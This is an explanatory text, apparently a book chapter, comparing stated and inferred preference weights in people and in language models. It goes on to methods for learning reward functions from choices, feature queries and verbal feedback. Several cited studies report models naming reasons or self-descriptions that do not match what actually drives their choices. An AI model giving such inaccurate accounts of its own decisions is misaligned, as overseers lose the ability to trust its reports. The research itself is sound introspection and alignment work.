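
| | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First renter, inferred | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| First renter, stated | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Second renter, inferred | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Second renter, stated | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Within each renter, the stated and inferred weights have a correlation of 0.92, because both renters know that rent matters most to them and size least. But the renter whose choices put more weight on rent states a lower weight for it than the other renter does, so a comparison between them would suggest that they know their own preferences very poorly. The comparison within a person is more relevant to software that serves one renter, but the comparison between people shows whether a renter's statement adds anything to what is known about most renters.

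The number of choices matters too. Fourteen choices give much noisier weights than 100, and Cash and Oppenheimer's software compensates by pulling each person's weights towards the average. The largest weight it inferred for anyone was 70%, whereas about 8% of participants stated a weight above that, and some of those stated weights may have been accurate.

However, the long series of questions in the studies by Morris and colleagues may have made it easier for participants to report their weights. Cash and Oppenheimer suspect that making more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards simple rules, which are easy to report. Morris and colleagues accept that the repetitive, low-stakes choices in their studies may have had this effect, but point out that people with more complex strategies also reported their weights well.

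In one of the school studies, Cash and Oppenheimer added an overall grade from an invented ratings website. The grade had an average weight of 12% to 17% in participants' choices, depending on the version, but participants reported a weight of only 6% to 12%. They understated its weight, which is the opposite of the error Slovic and Lichtenstein described. People may not like to admit that they relied on a rating.

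The method of inference could explain some of that gap. The software estimates a value for each level of a feature, and the inferred weight is proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest values. If people ignored the grade, the estimates for its levels would still differ by chance, so its inferred weight would be above zero. With five levels and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by about 2.3 standard errors on average.

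### Making the comparison fair

Before comparing stated and inferred weights, the statistician should convert both to the same units and ranges. Otherwise rent's importance to the renter could be 40% in one set and 77% in the other, even though the weights are the same.

The scale can also create a false disagreement, because between two people with the same tastes, the one who chooses more consistently has larger fitted coefficients. Dividing each person's coefficients by their total importance, or comparing trade-offs, avoids this.

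Another problem with percentages is that they must add up to 100. Overstating the weight on rent by 10 points means understating other weights by a total of 10, so one mistake appears at least twice. Cash and Oppenheimer reduce this problem by taking the logarithm of each weight and subtracting the person's average logarithm, but this makes small weights more influential, because the difference between 1% and 2% counts as much as the difference between 30% and 60%.

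The last step is to allow for noise. Suppose each measured weight is the true weight plus a random error, and that the errors in stated and inferred weights are independent. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that isn't due to error. Independent errors don't change the covariance between the two sets of weights, but they make both sets more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so noise lowers it:

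observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of inferred weights)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.62. A researcher who ignored the noise would conclude that people know their weights only moderately well.

Cash and Oppenheimer's first study of homes allows this correction because participants repeated the whole task a day or two later. Averaged over the six features, the correlation between sessions was 0.76 for stated weights and 0.47 for inferred weights. If these are the reliabilities, the highest observable correlation between stated and inferred weights was √(0.76 × 0.47), or 0.60. The observed correlation in the first session was 0.54, so the corrected correlation is about 0.90.

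This estimate may be too high. If people's preferences changed between sessions, comparing sessions makes the inferred weights look noisier than they were within each session. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the inferred weights would have had a correlation of 0.75 between sessions if each participant had followed their first-session preferences without error in the second. Using 0.75 as the reliability gives a corrected correlation of 0.72.

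Which figure is better depends on why people were inconsistent. Cash and Oppenheimer suggest that inconsistency may itself be a failure of self-knowledge, in which case 0.72 would be better. But a renter can know exactly what 10 minutes are worth to them and still choose inconsistently when two flats are nearly equal. If the inconsistency is this kind of noise, 0.90 would be better. Both figures show much closer agreement than the raw 0.54.

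The corrected figure is too high if a passing mood affects both the choices and the statements that follow, because the errors then aren't independent. The correction also can't detect a bias that everyone shares. If every renter overstated the weight on energy efficiency by 10 points, the correlation across people for that feature would stay the same, but a machine using the statements would spend too much on insulation.

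### Accuracy without introspection

Accurate reports don't prove that people can observe their own decision-making. A renter who remembers taking the cheaper flat nine times out of ten could infer from those choices that rent matters to them, as an observer could. They might also rely on common knowledge about what renters want.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people only infer their weights from their own choices. If they do, observers who see those choices should report the weights about as accurately. Each observer saw all 100 pairs that one earlier participant had faced, along with that person's choices, and then reported the person's weights. The researchers paid observers according to their accuracy, whereas the original participants had no such incentive.

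| | People reporting their own weights | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Observers estimated people's weights fairly well for homes, so a good part of the agreement between stated and inferred weights doesn't require introspection. But people were clearly better at reporting their own weights. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in inferred weights as observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. People were also better than observers at reporting which shortcuts they had used.

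The advantage could still come from private knowledge rather than introspection. Someone might remember hating a small flat years ago and conclude that size must have mattered. If private knowledge explained the advantage, people with more experience of choosing homes should have given better reports, and observers should have done better with people similar to themselves. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern. They suggest a stronger test in which researchers subtly change how people choose, for example with a visual cue whose effect is hard to guess, and see whether those people can report the change.

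A designer building a reward function mainly needs accurate weights, but the source of their accuracy affects how much statements add to choices. If the renter worked out the weights only by remembering the choices, the statistician already has the same evidence and can analyse it better. A statement helps more when the renter knows something that the recorded choices don't reveal.

### Preferences learned from experience

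Participants in these studies chose from tables that listed every feature. People usually have to notice features for themselves, and their stated preferences then match their reactions much less closely. Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood (2019), in *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?*, review evidence on romantic partners. When people judge photographs or written descriptions, how much they say they value a trait correlates at about 0.20 with how strongly that trait affects their liking. In face-to-face meetings, the correlation is below 0.05.

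To study how people form such preferences, Eastwick and colleagues invented a trait called "Melb". Participants went on imaginary dates with 24 people who had different amounts of Melb, and gained or lost 10 points on each date. They then reported how much they valued Melb in a partner. Their answers closely matched how well Melb had predicted the points when it was the only trait, but less closely when there was a second trait.

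Participants also reported valuing Melb more when the people they dated had more of it on average, even when Melb predicted the points equally well. A renter who has viewed mostly large flats might overstate the importance of size for the same reason. The statistician could reduce this bias by asking about a specific trade-off, such as how much more rent the renter would pay for 10 extra square metres.

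### Priorities for AI responses

The features of an AI system's answer are harder to define than rent or floor area. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want from such answers with how they rate them. They used the public data set PRISM, in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, safety and creativity. Each participant then held about six conversations. In the first turn of each, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 ratings of answers from 21 models, all available in late 2023.

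Chen and colleagues first matched each quality to something a program could measure in the text. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safety they counted phrases of caution. They then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to its text measure. On average they didn't. The planned test gave an extra 0.09 rating points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. (One unit here is a standard deviation of both the person's priorities and the text measure.)

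This could mean that people don't know what they want, or that counting capitalised words is a poor way to measure factuality. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues also scored each language model on qualities such as safety, using other participants' average ratings. Priorities did matter for these perceived qualities. When the analysis included both kinds of measure, the average extra weight was 0.85 points for perceived qualities and 0.00 for text measures.

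The same problem could arise with flats. A renter says that a convenient location is important, and the statistician measures distance to the city centre. If the renter meant distance to a station, their statement will look wrong even if they know their preferences perfectly.

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link between priorities and text measures, which can overlap:

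| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| People lack self-insight | Agreement stays weak even with measures that match what people perceive | Agreement was clear with perceived qualities |
| The measures don't match the qualities | Agreement improves as the measures get closer to perceptions | It rose from 0.00 to 0.85. A mixture of text measures designed to predict perceptions gave 0.33, not clearly different from either |
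| Averaging over many raters, or a general liking for good models, creates the agreement | Agreement doesn't depend on the particular quality | It remained after they removed general quality (0.29) and vanished when they paired priorities with the wrong qualities (−0.06) |
| Preferences depend on the situation | Weights change with the request | Length mattered more for long prompts and controversial topics |

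Poor measurement is probably a large part of the explanation, since most of the text measures had little relation to how people perceived the matching quality. But comparing the text measures with the perceived scores isn't entirely fair. Scores based on many people's perceptions are more reliable than counts of words in one answer, so some of the improvement may come from lower noise. The perceived scores also describe a model as a whole instead of the particular answer.

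Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. People saw longer answers as more factual, so someone who rewards length may believe they are rewarding factuality.

Participants who asked for shorter answers when commenting on their other conversations gave length less weight in their choices, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. For a person who asked for shorter answers every time, the estimated effect would be −6.2 points, about enough to cancel the usual reward for length. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used only earlier conversations. The size of the effect is uncertain because their program found only about a fifth of these requests and flagged some comments that were not requests.

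Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. A designer who wants to know how long answers should be would therefore do better to ask about length directly.

Individual weights were too noisy for the kind of comparison Morris and colleagues made. Weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average. Using all the conversations would raise the reliability to about 0.04, so by the noise formula, even perfect self-knowledge couldn't produce a correlation above about 0.2. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating how weights varied with priorities across everyone at once, which doesn't require an accurate estimate for each person.

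### Predicting new choices

Agreement between stated and inferred weights doesn't show which set is better when they differ. One way to find out is to use both to predict choices that played no part in the fitting. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study of homes, the two sessions make this possible:

| Weights | Choices predicted in the same session | Choices predicted in the other session |
|---|---|---|
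| Inferred | 92.9% to 93.4% | 83.1% to 83.6% |
| Stated | 82.5% to 83.0% | 80.8% to 81.5% |

Within a session, the inferred weights' lead of about 10 percentage points over the stated weights is misleading because the software fitted the inferred weights to the same choices. On choices from the other session, the lead falls to about 2 points. Both sets of weights do well compared with guessing among three homes, which would be right 33% of the time.

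However, the predictions from stated weights also relied on people's choices. For both predictions, Cash and Oppenheimer used those choices to work out which levels of each feature people preferred, such as a large or small garden. The high scores are also weak evidence that either set of weights is accurate, since crude weights often predict well. Comparing the predictions from stated weights with predictions that weight every feature equally would show how much the stated weights contributed.

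In market research, Netzer and Srinivasan found no gain from adding product comparisons to simple ratings in a camera study, so choices don't always improve on statements. A designer with held-out choices should test both methods against them.

For AI responses, personal information added very little to predictive accuracy. Chen and colleagues started with a model that ignored differences between people and ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. They tried adding stated priorities in four ways, none of which produced a detectable improvement. Participants' comments and their past ratings of each language model each produced a gain of 0.13 percentage points, the largest from any personal information. Only the gain from comments was distinguishable from zero, before any correction for making 12 comparisons. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike gained 1.11 points.

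This doesn't show that people want the same things. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people valued length and several other features, but six conversations were too few to estimate these differences for each person. Someone who used an assistant every day would provide far more evidence. Without that much evidence, a developer may gain more from improving the model of what most people want than from personalising it.

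If we test a model by how well it predicts people's choices, we assume that the machine should match those choices. Another approach is to ask people which model represents them better. In WeBuildAI (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues did this with people involved in a service that distributes donated food. Participants stated rules for one model and made pairwise choices to train another, then judged models of both kinds. This lets people reject a model that accurately copies choices they regret. But their judgement is also a statement, so it can go wrong in the same ways as stated weights. People may also prefer a clear set of rules to an accurate model that is hard to follow.

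People's choices can also be poor guides to what they will enjoy. In the study of songs, Cash and Oppenheimer had participants choose between three songs from descriptions of features such as tempo and length, and then listen to all three. Only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The others rated their chosen song an average of 27 points below their favourite on a 100-point scale of enjoyment. This gap tended to be larger for people whose stated and inferred weights were further apart, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Software that picks songs for people to enjoy would learn more from ratings given after listening than from either set of weights.

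## The same comparison in language models

When a person's stated and inferred weights disagree, either set could be wrong, because nobody knows the person's true weights. A language model allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can draw weights at random, train the model to choose by them, and then ask it what they are. The experimenter can also put the same questions to a copy of the model without this training, and ask each question in a new conversation so that no answer influences the next.

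### Training in random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 decision-makers, most of them named after characters from fiction and myth, and gave each one a single kind of choice. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five features, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

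The researchers generated 50 choices for each character, who always took the option with the higher weighted sum. They trained both models on these 5,000 choices, which never mentioned the weights. They then gave the models 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to infer the weights from the models' answers. The inferred weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly.

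To get stated weights, the researchers showed the models ten more pairs per character. They told the models not to give a choice, but to report how heavily they had weighted each of the five features, using numbers between −100 and 100. The researchers averaged the ten reports for each character and compared the averages with the inferred weights rather than the target weights, since an accurate report should describe the weights the model actually uses.

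| Reports compared with inferred weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, reports from the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in weights, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model already had, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the model already had, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

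The first row shows that common sense about what people want from a condo doesn't explain the reports. The models couldn't have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices either, because the choices and reports were in separate conversations.

For the third row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. No model had seen the stated weights of the characters it was tested on, so the training must have taught something more general than the answers for particular characters.

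The last two rows cover about 100 new characters with new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The researchers hadn't trained in any preferences for these characters, so the models relied on what they already expected each one to like. Without randomly assigned weights, common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. The improvement after training is harder to explain by common sense, but some of it could come from learning to use the scale. A model might answer +80 for noise because noise matters a lot, when a dislike of noise should be −80. Training on examples with many negative weights would correct this without improving the model's knowledge of its own preferences.

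### How much a correlation of 0.75 reveals

Plunkett and colleagues consider the trained models about as accurate as people, citing the correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for choices between homes. That figure isn't quite comparable with those for the models, because it is an average of each person's own correlation, whereas the models' figures pool 500 weights from all 100 characters.

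As with people, a high correlation doesn't require accurate trade-offs. If every reported weight had the right sign but the same size, the correlation with actual weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 would be 0.87. A correlation of 0.75 therefore doesn't establish that a model's reports show accurately whether ceiling height matters twice as much as noise or half as much, which a designer would need to know for a reward function.

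Noise in the inferred weights, however, lowers the correlation, as it did for people. If GPT-4o had learned the targets perfectly, and its 0.84 was below 1 only because 50 choices give imprecise estimates, correcting for that noise would raise the correlations from 0.54 to 0.64 and from 0.74 to 0.88. This is the largest correction consistent with the 0.84. The right one is probably smaller, since GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned every weight exactly.

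### Accurate reports without introspection

Training on Macbeth's choices changes how the model chooses for Macbeth, and it may separately teach the model to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model's report would then be accurate even if it didn't depend on the weights that determine its choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, and included their own experiment among those it affects. They argue that a model relying on stored facts about itself may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a fact for every situation.

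*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two requirements for introspection. The report must depend on something inside the model that the input doesn't reveal (privileged access), and the model must represent its own processing instead of merely reacting to it (second-order computation). For example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passes a threshold could be very accurate without representing anything about itself.

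The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues has been called the most carefully controlled positive result in this area. Because the weights were random, the result is good evidence of privileged access, at least compared with an observer who sees only the prompt. An observer who could ask the model for thousands of choices could infer the weights, as the researchers did. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model uses second-order computation, because a model that retrieved a stored fact about Macbeth would give the same answers. It also concerns stable traits, so it doesn't test whether a report describes the computation behind one particular choice.

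Singh and colleagues tested other designs and found them weaker. In one, earlier researchers had asked models to predict a label calculated from the models' own internal states. The label reflected how strongly a model held a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" when the prompt contradicted it. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For Llama 3-70B, the classifiers were right 49% to 57% of the time, compared with 46% to 54% for the model itself. Success at this task therefore doesn't require access to internal states.

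The other design came from Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who had found that Claude models could sometimes detect a concept that a researcher had inserted into their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials with no insertion, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as insertions too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting that someone had changed their internal states.

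A more direct test for causal bypassing is to change an internal value and see whether the report changes to match. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with simple signals, such as the activity of a single neuron, mainly in models with one or two billion parameters. After ordinary training on correct reports, the models reported natural values accurately, but when the researchers replaced a value, the models often failed to report the new one, especially in later parts of the network. Training on replaced values fixed much of the problem. The reports that Plunkett and colleagues improved through training could have the same weakness, but this would be harder to test because a preference for high ceilings is much harder to locate and replace than the activity of one neuron.

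### Where the preferences are stored

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for a link between choices and reports. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that determine what a network does. (Parameters are also called weights, but they are not preference weights.) They left the original parameters unchanged and trained small additions, called adapters, only on examples of choices.

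Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between their inferred weights and the targets. Only the 32-billion-parameter model learned to report its weights accurately, and it did so late in training:

| Stage of training | Inferred weights and targets | Stated and inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

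A developer who stopped training once the choices looked good would have had a model that described its preferences badly. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations between stated and inferred weights, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain. Letting the largest model reason before answering mostly avoided the poor reports early in training, though the researchers evaluated only one training run this way.

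A network processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters layer by layer from the largest model, which has 64 layers, and found that the accurate version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate version. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports were much more accurate than with adapters in every layer. Putting adapters only in later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from training fewer parameters. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use preferences only if they are stored early enough.

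Finally, they tested whether choices and reports rely on the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter added to the early, inaccurate checkpoint and the other to the late, accurate one. Both adapters chose well, but only the one on the late checkpoint reported well. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

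They checked this by switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and testing it on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their full effect. This is evidence against causal bypassing, because the reports seem to draw on the parameters that produce the choices. It doesn't establish second-order computation, since both tasks could rely on the same stored preference.

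Every accurate adapter used the checkpoint with more training, so some of the difference in similarity could come from the extra training rather than from accuracy. A comparison of 100 characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, but it found a correlation between similarity and accuracy of only 0.20 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.38). The scores for accurate and inaccurate adapters also overlapped, so the method can't reliably judge a single model. In a partial repeat with Google's Gemma-4, an accurate 31-billion-parameter model also stored its preferences early, but accurate reports didn't lag behind good choices.

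### Newer models and the preferences they already have

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared models' stated priorities with weights fitted to their choices. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, and had not trained any preferences into them. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four features. After each choice, the model named one feature as the most important. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems and used it to predict choices on 100 others.

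They also used the fitted weights to identify the main driver of each choice, which is the feature whose weight times the difference between the options most favours the predicted option. For example, when our renter picks flat B over flat A, the main driver is rent, because B is $200 cheaper but worse on commute and size.

The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the models named the feature it identified as the main driver of the choice only 61.0% of the time. The rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it. Some of the mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. In those cases, the models named a different feature 42% of the time, compared with 11% when one feature clearly dominated.

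A mismatch could also mean that the regression was wrong and the model had named the right feature. Freedman and Toni tested this on 314 mismatches by removing one feature from the descriptions. Removing the feature the regression identified changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the feature the model had named. The regression was therefore usually the better guide to the model's choices, but the stated features had some influence too.

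*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found similarly partial agreement in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model matched clients with financial advisers and named the three client features that had influenced it most. The study measured influence by changing the input instead of fitting weights. In 58% of these recommendations, changing some unnamed feature altered the decision more often than changing one of the named features. Broad self-descriptions can be even less accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' questionnaire answers about their habits and people's ratings of the models' behaviour.

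Weights fitted to one model's judgements can be very consistent without applying to another model. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights to the judgements of several language models. Two halves of one model's judgements gave nearly the same weights, with a reliability of at least 0.91, but the average correlation between different models was 0.61. A developer who switches to a new model therefore has to repeat the comparison.

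Some choices barely depend on the options' features. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had Qwen3.5 models play a patient, a physician and an operations manager choosing between plans for an emergency department. The choices depended largely on which plan came first. Adding the differences in waiting time and opening hours clearly improved predictions for only two of the six combinations of model and role. For the other four, there is little evidence that the choices followed any weights, so a mismatch between stated and fitted weights would be weak evidence about self-knowledge.

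## Turning stated feature preferences into a reward function

A renter who says that 10 minutes of travel is worth $50 has almost stated a weight. People usually say something vaguer, such as "I took it because of the rent". To infer a reward function from such a remark, a statistician can treat it as evidence about the weights, as with a choice. This means assuming how likely a person with any given weights would be to make the remark, then applying Bayes' rule as before. For choices, the Bradley-Terry model gives that probability. No model of statements is as well established, so researchers have to propose one for each kind of statement, and a poor model can lead them to the wrong weights even when the remark is honest.

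### Naming the feature that mattered most

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan have a person choose between two options and then name the feature most responsible for their preference. The second question is a feature query. A feature's contribution to the difference in value is its weight times the feature difference, and the model assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest contribution, whichever option it favours:

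P(naming feature f) = exp(s|w_f x_f|) / Σ exp(s|w_i x_i|)

The sum runs over all the features, and s is a scale for feature answers, separate from the one for choices. For flats A and B, the contributions of rent, commute and size are −2, 1 and 0.8. When s is 1, our renter names rent 60% of the time, commute 22% and size 18%. When s is 2.5, the renter names rent 88% of the time.

The paper's main formula, as printed, takes the absolute value of the feature difference but not of the weight. A strong dislike of high rent would then make rent *less* likely to come up, and the formula would give 5%, 13% and 82% for our renter. A later formula takes the absolute value of the whole contribution, which fits the verbal description of the model and gives the 60%, 22% and 18%.

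To see what a feature answer adds, suppose again that 10 minutes are equally likely to be worth $50 or $150 to the renter, with weights of −1 for rent and 0.8 for size in both cases. The renter takes flat B and names rent:

| Evidence | Probability if 10 minutes are worth $50 | Probability if they are worth $150 | Resulting probability of $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes flat B | 55% | 14% | 79% |
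| Names rent | 60% | 25% | 71% |
| Both | 33% | 4% | 90% |

Feature answers can also distinguish between renters whom no number of choices could tell apart. In the market where every extra $100 of rent buys 5 more square metres, a renter with weights of −2, −0.5 and 2.8 makes each choice with the same probability as ours. But for flats A and B, that renter would name the commute 4% of the time, while ours would name it 22% of the time.

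These gains depend on the answer model. The last row of the table multiplies the first two, which assumes that the choice and the feature answer are independent once the weights are known. Under that assumption, a renter could take B and name the commute, even though B's commute is longer. Basu and colleagues mention a stricter alternative in which people name only features that fit their choice. Rent is the only feature that favours B, so both kinds of renter would always name it after taking B. The answer would add no information, and the probability of $50 would stay at 79%.

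Basu and colleagues tested their version on simulated driving, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. They simulated people with 20 sets of true weights, who each answered up to 40 questions. With both error-free and noisy answers, adding feature queries to choices raised the probability assigned to the true weights and reduced the reward the car lost when it drove by the learned weights. When the simulated people answered feature queries more randomly than assumed in the model, performance fell towards that of choices alone.

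In the pilot described earlier, feature queries were associated with a rise in the estimated scale from 1.6 to 5.65. Participants mostly agreed that the queries helped them compare (6.0 out of 7).

In simulations with one set of true weights, letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature query raised the final probability of those weights from 0.012 to 0.016. The researchers then had the algorithm predict when people would give that answer, so that it could avoid wasting questions. Oddly, the probability dropped to 0.003, about as low as with no feature queries.

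Basu and colleagues suspect that the prediction interacts badly with volume removal, their rule for choosing questions. Bıyık and colleagues later found that this rule could favour useless questions. The algorithm also discards evidence when someone skips a question. In Basu and colleagues' model, people say "I don't know" when the features contribute about equally, so that answer reveals a good deal about the weights.

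Ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each type. They then compared the two resulting driving styles in 10 new situations and chose the one learned with feature queries 74% of the time. Each feature query required two answers instead of one, so the study doesn't establish which method makes better use of people's time.

### Comparing options one feature at a time

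Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for more detail. A person says which option they prefer overall, and then which they prefer on each feature, such as the rent of flat A or the rent of flat B. The program fits the reward function by minimising a joint loss:

loss = (1 − b) × choice loss + b × feature loss

Each part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answers under a Bradley-Terry model. The choice loss uses the total values of the two options, and the feature loss uses their scores on one feature at a time. b sets the balance between the two losses, and b = 0.5 worked best in the experiments.

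Feature answers of this kind mostly show whether a higher or lower value is better. With a single weight per feature, the log-odds that our renter prefers A's rent to B's are −2, so the model predicts that they will prefer the *higher* rent 12% of the time, which hardly anyone would do. If the renter always prefers the lower rent, the feature loss keeps falling as the rent weight grows, which is the same problem as separation in ordinary choices.

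The model Peng and colleagues use can avoid this because it learns a score for each feature and then a separate weight for that score. It can learn from answers about features that a pleasant smell is better than a stinky one in a mushroom, but it still needs choices between whole mushrooms to learn how much smell matters compared with colour.

### What people leave out

Peng and colleagues also ask people to describe the features that mattered to their choice. They treat any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. To create more data, they swap the two options' values on the omitted features and assume the person would still choose the same option.

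For example, suppose someone prefers option (0, 1) to option (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, perhaps how poisonous a mushroom is. The program swaps the second feature's values and adds a comparison in which they prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1). It does this for every combination of omitted features, so a single choice with five omitted features can become 32 comparisons.

But people also leave out features that matter to them. Suppose flat C is $300 cheaper than flat D and 20 minutes closer to work. Our renter chooses C and says only that "it's closer", because the appeal of lower rent is too obvious to mention. The program swaps the rents, making C $300 more expensive than D, and records that the renter still prefers C. But our renter would then choose C only 12% of the time.

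A feature may also go unmentioned because it is the same in both options. If both flats cost $1,100, swapping the rents changes nothing. Peng and colleagues use the swap because it is more cautious than another version they describe, which treats omitted features as irrelevant in general and lets them take any value. That version could add a comparison in which the renter chooses the closer flat at $1,500 over the other at $800.

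Even swaps that the renter would agree with can produce the wrong weights. Suppose our renter takes flat B over flat A and mentions only rent. The program adds three comparisons by swapping the commutes, the sizes or both, and the renter would choose the flat with B's rent in 86% to 98% of these. But across the four comparisons, the chosen flat has the longer commute twice and the shorter one twice, and size is balanced in the same way. A fit with a ridge penalty therefore gives commute and size weights of exactly zero, even though the renter meant only that rent mattered most.

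In the first test of the method, simulated people compared mushrooms with six features and listed exactly the features that counted in their reward function, so omissions reliably meant indifference. The method learned the reward from fewer examples when it combined choices with both feature preferences and swaps than when it used choices alone or added only one of the two. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered, which is when an omission is most likely to mean indifference.

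In a second test, GPT-4 converted real descriptions of flight preferences into lists of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than the method that used only choices, so it can work even when some descriptions are imperfect.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each of three methods, and gave them reward functions to apply to mushrooms. The combined method learned the most accurate rewards. People who compared every feature took longer and found the task more frustrating than those who only made choices. People who compared every feature and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in either. An extra task is unlikely to reduce the effort, so this result may be due to chance, given the small groups.

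Behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way as an omission. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup, moving it past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The paper's model multiplies each feature's weight by the attention the person paid to that feature. The demonstrations reveal only the product, so a value near zero could mean indifference or inattention.

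Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names the ones it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that account for them. In a study with 12 people, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale. The reward got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance or only showed its current behaviour.

Much of the benefit came from the algorithm's assumption that people were attending to the named feature. When the researchers made that assumption in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. They had also told participants that all four features mattered, so the study couldn't test whether the robot's request helps identify people who are truly indifferent to a feature.

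### Praise, criticism and advice

People teaching a machine don't naturally keep to a list of features. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let teachers type whatever they liked. In their game, one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher could see what the shapes were worth and sent the player messages after each round.

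The 104 pairs played 10 rounds each. Messages in 63% of rounds contained praise or criticism, such as "Not a good move", and 34% contained descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad". Only 6% contained instructions about what the robot should have done.

The researchers' program reduces each message to two parts. Standard software for analysing sentiment supplies a number for how positive the message is. The program then works out which features the message is about and puts them in a list, f. For a description, these are the features the message names. For praise or criticism, they are the features of whatever the robot has just collected. The program assumes that

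sentiment = f·w + a normally distributed error

Learning the weights then becomes linear regression with a prior. "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of +13. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 25, and an error variance of 0.5, this message raises the estimated weight on blue squares to 12.7. Praise is less specific than a statement like this. If the robot has just collected equal numbers of blue squares and pink circles, "Keep it up excellent" raises both weights by the same amount, and only further messages can show which shapes are valuable.

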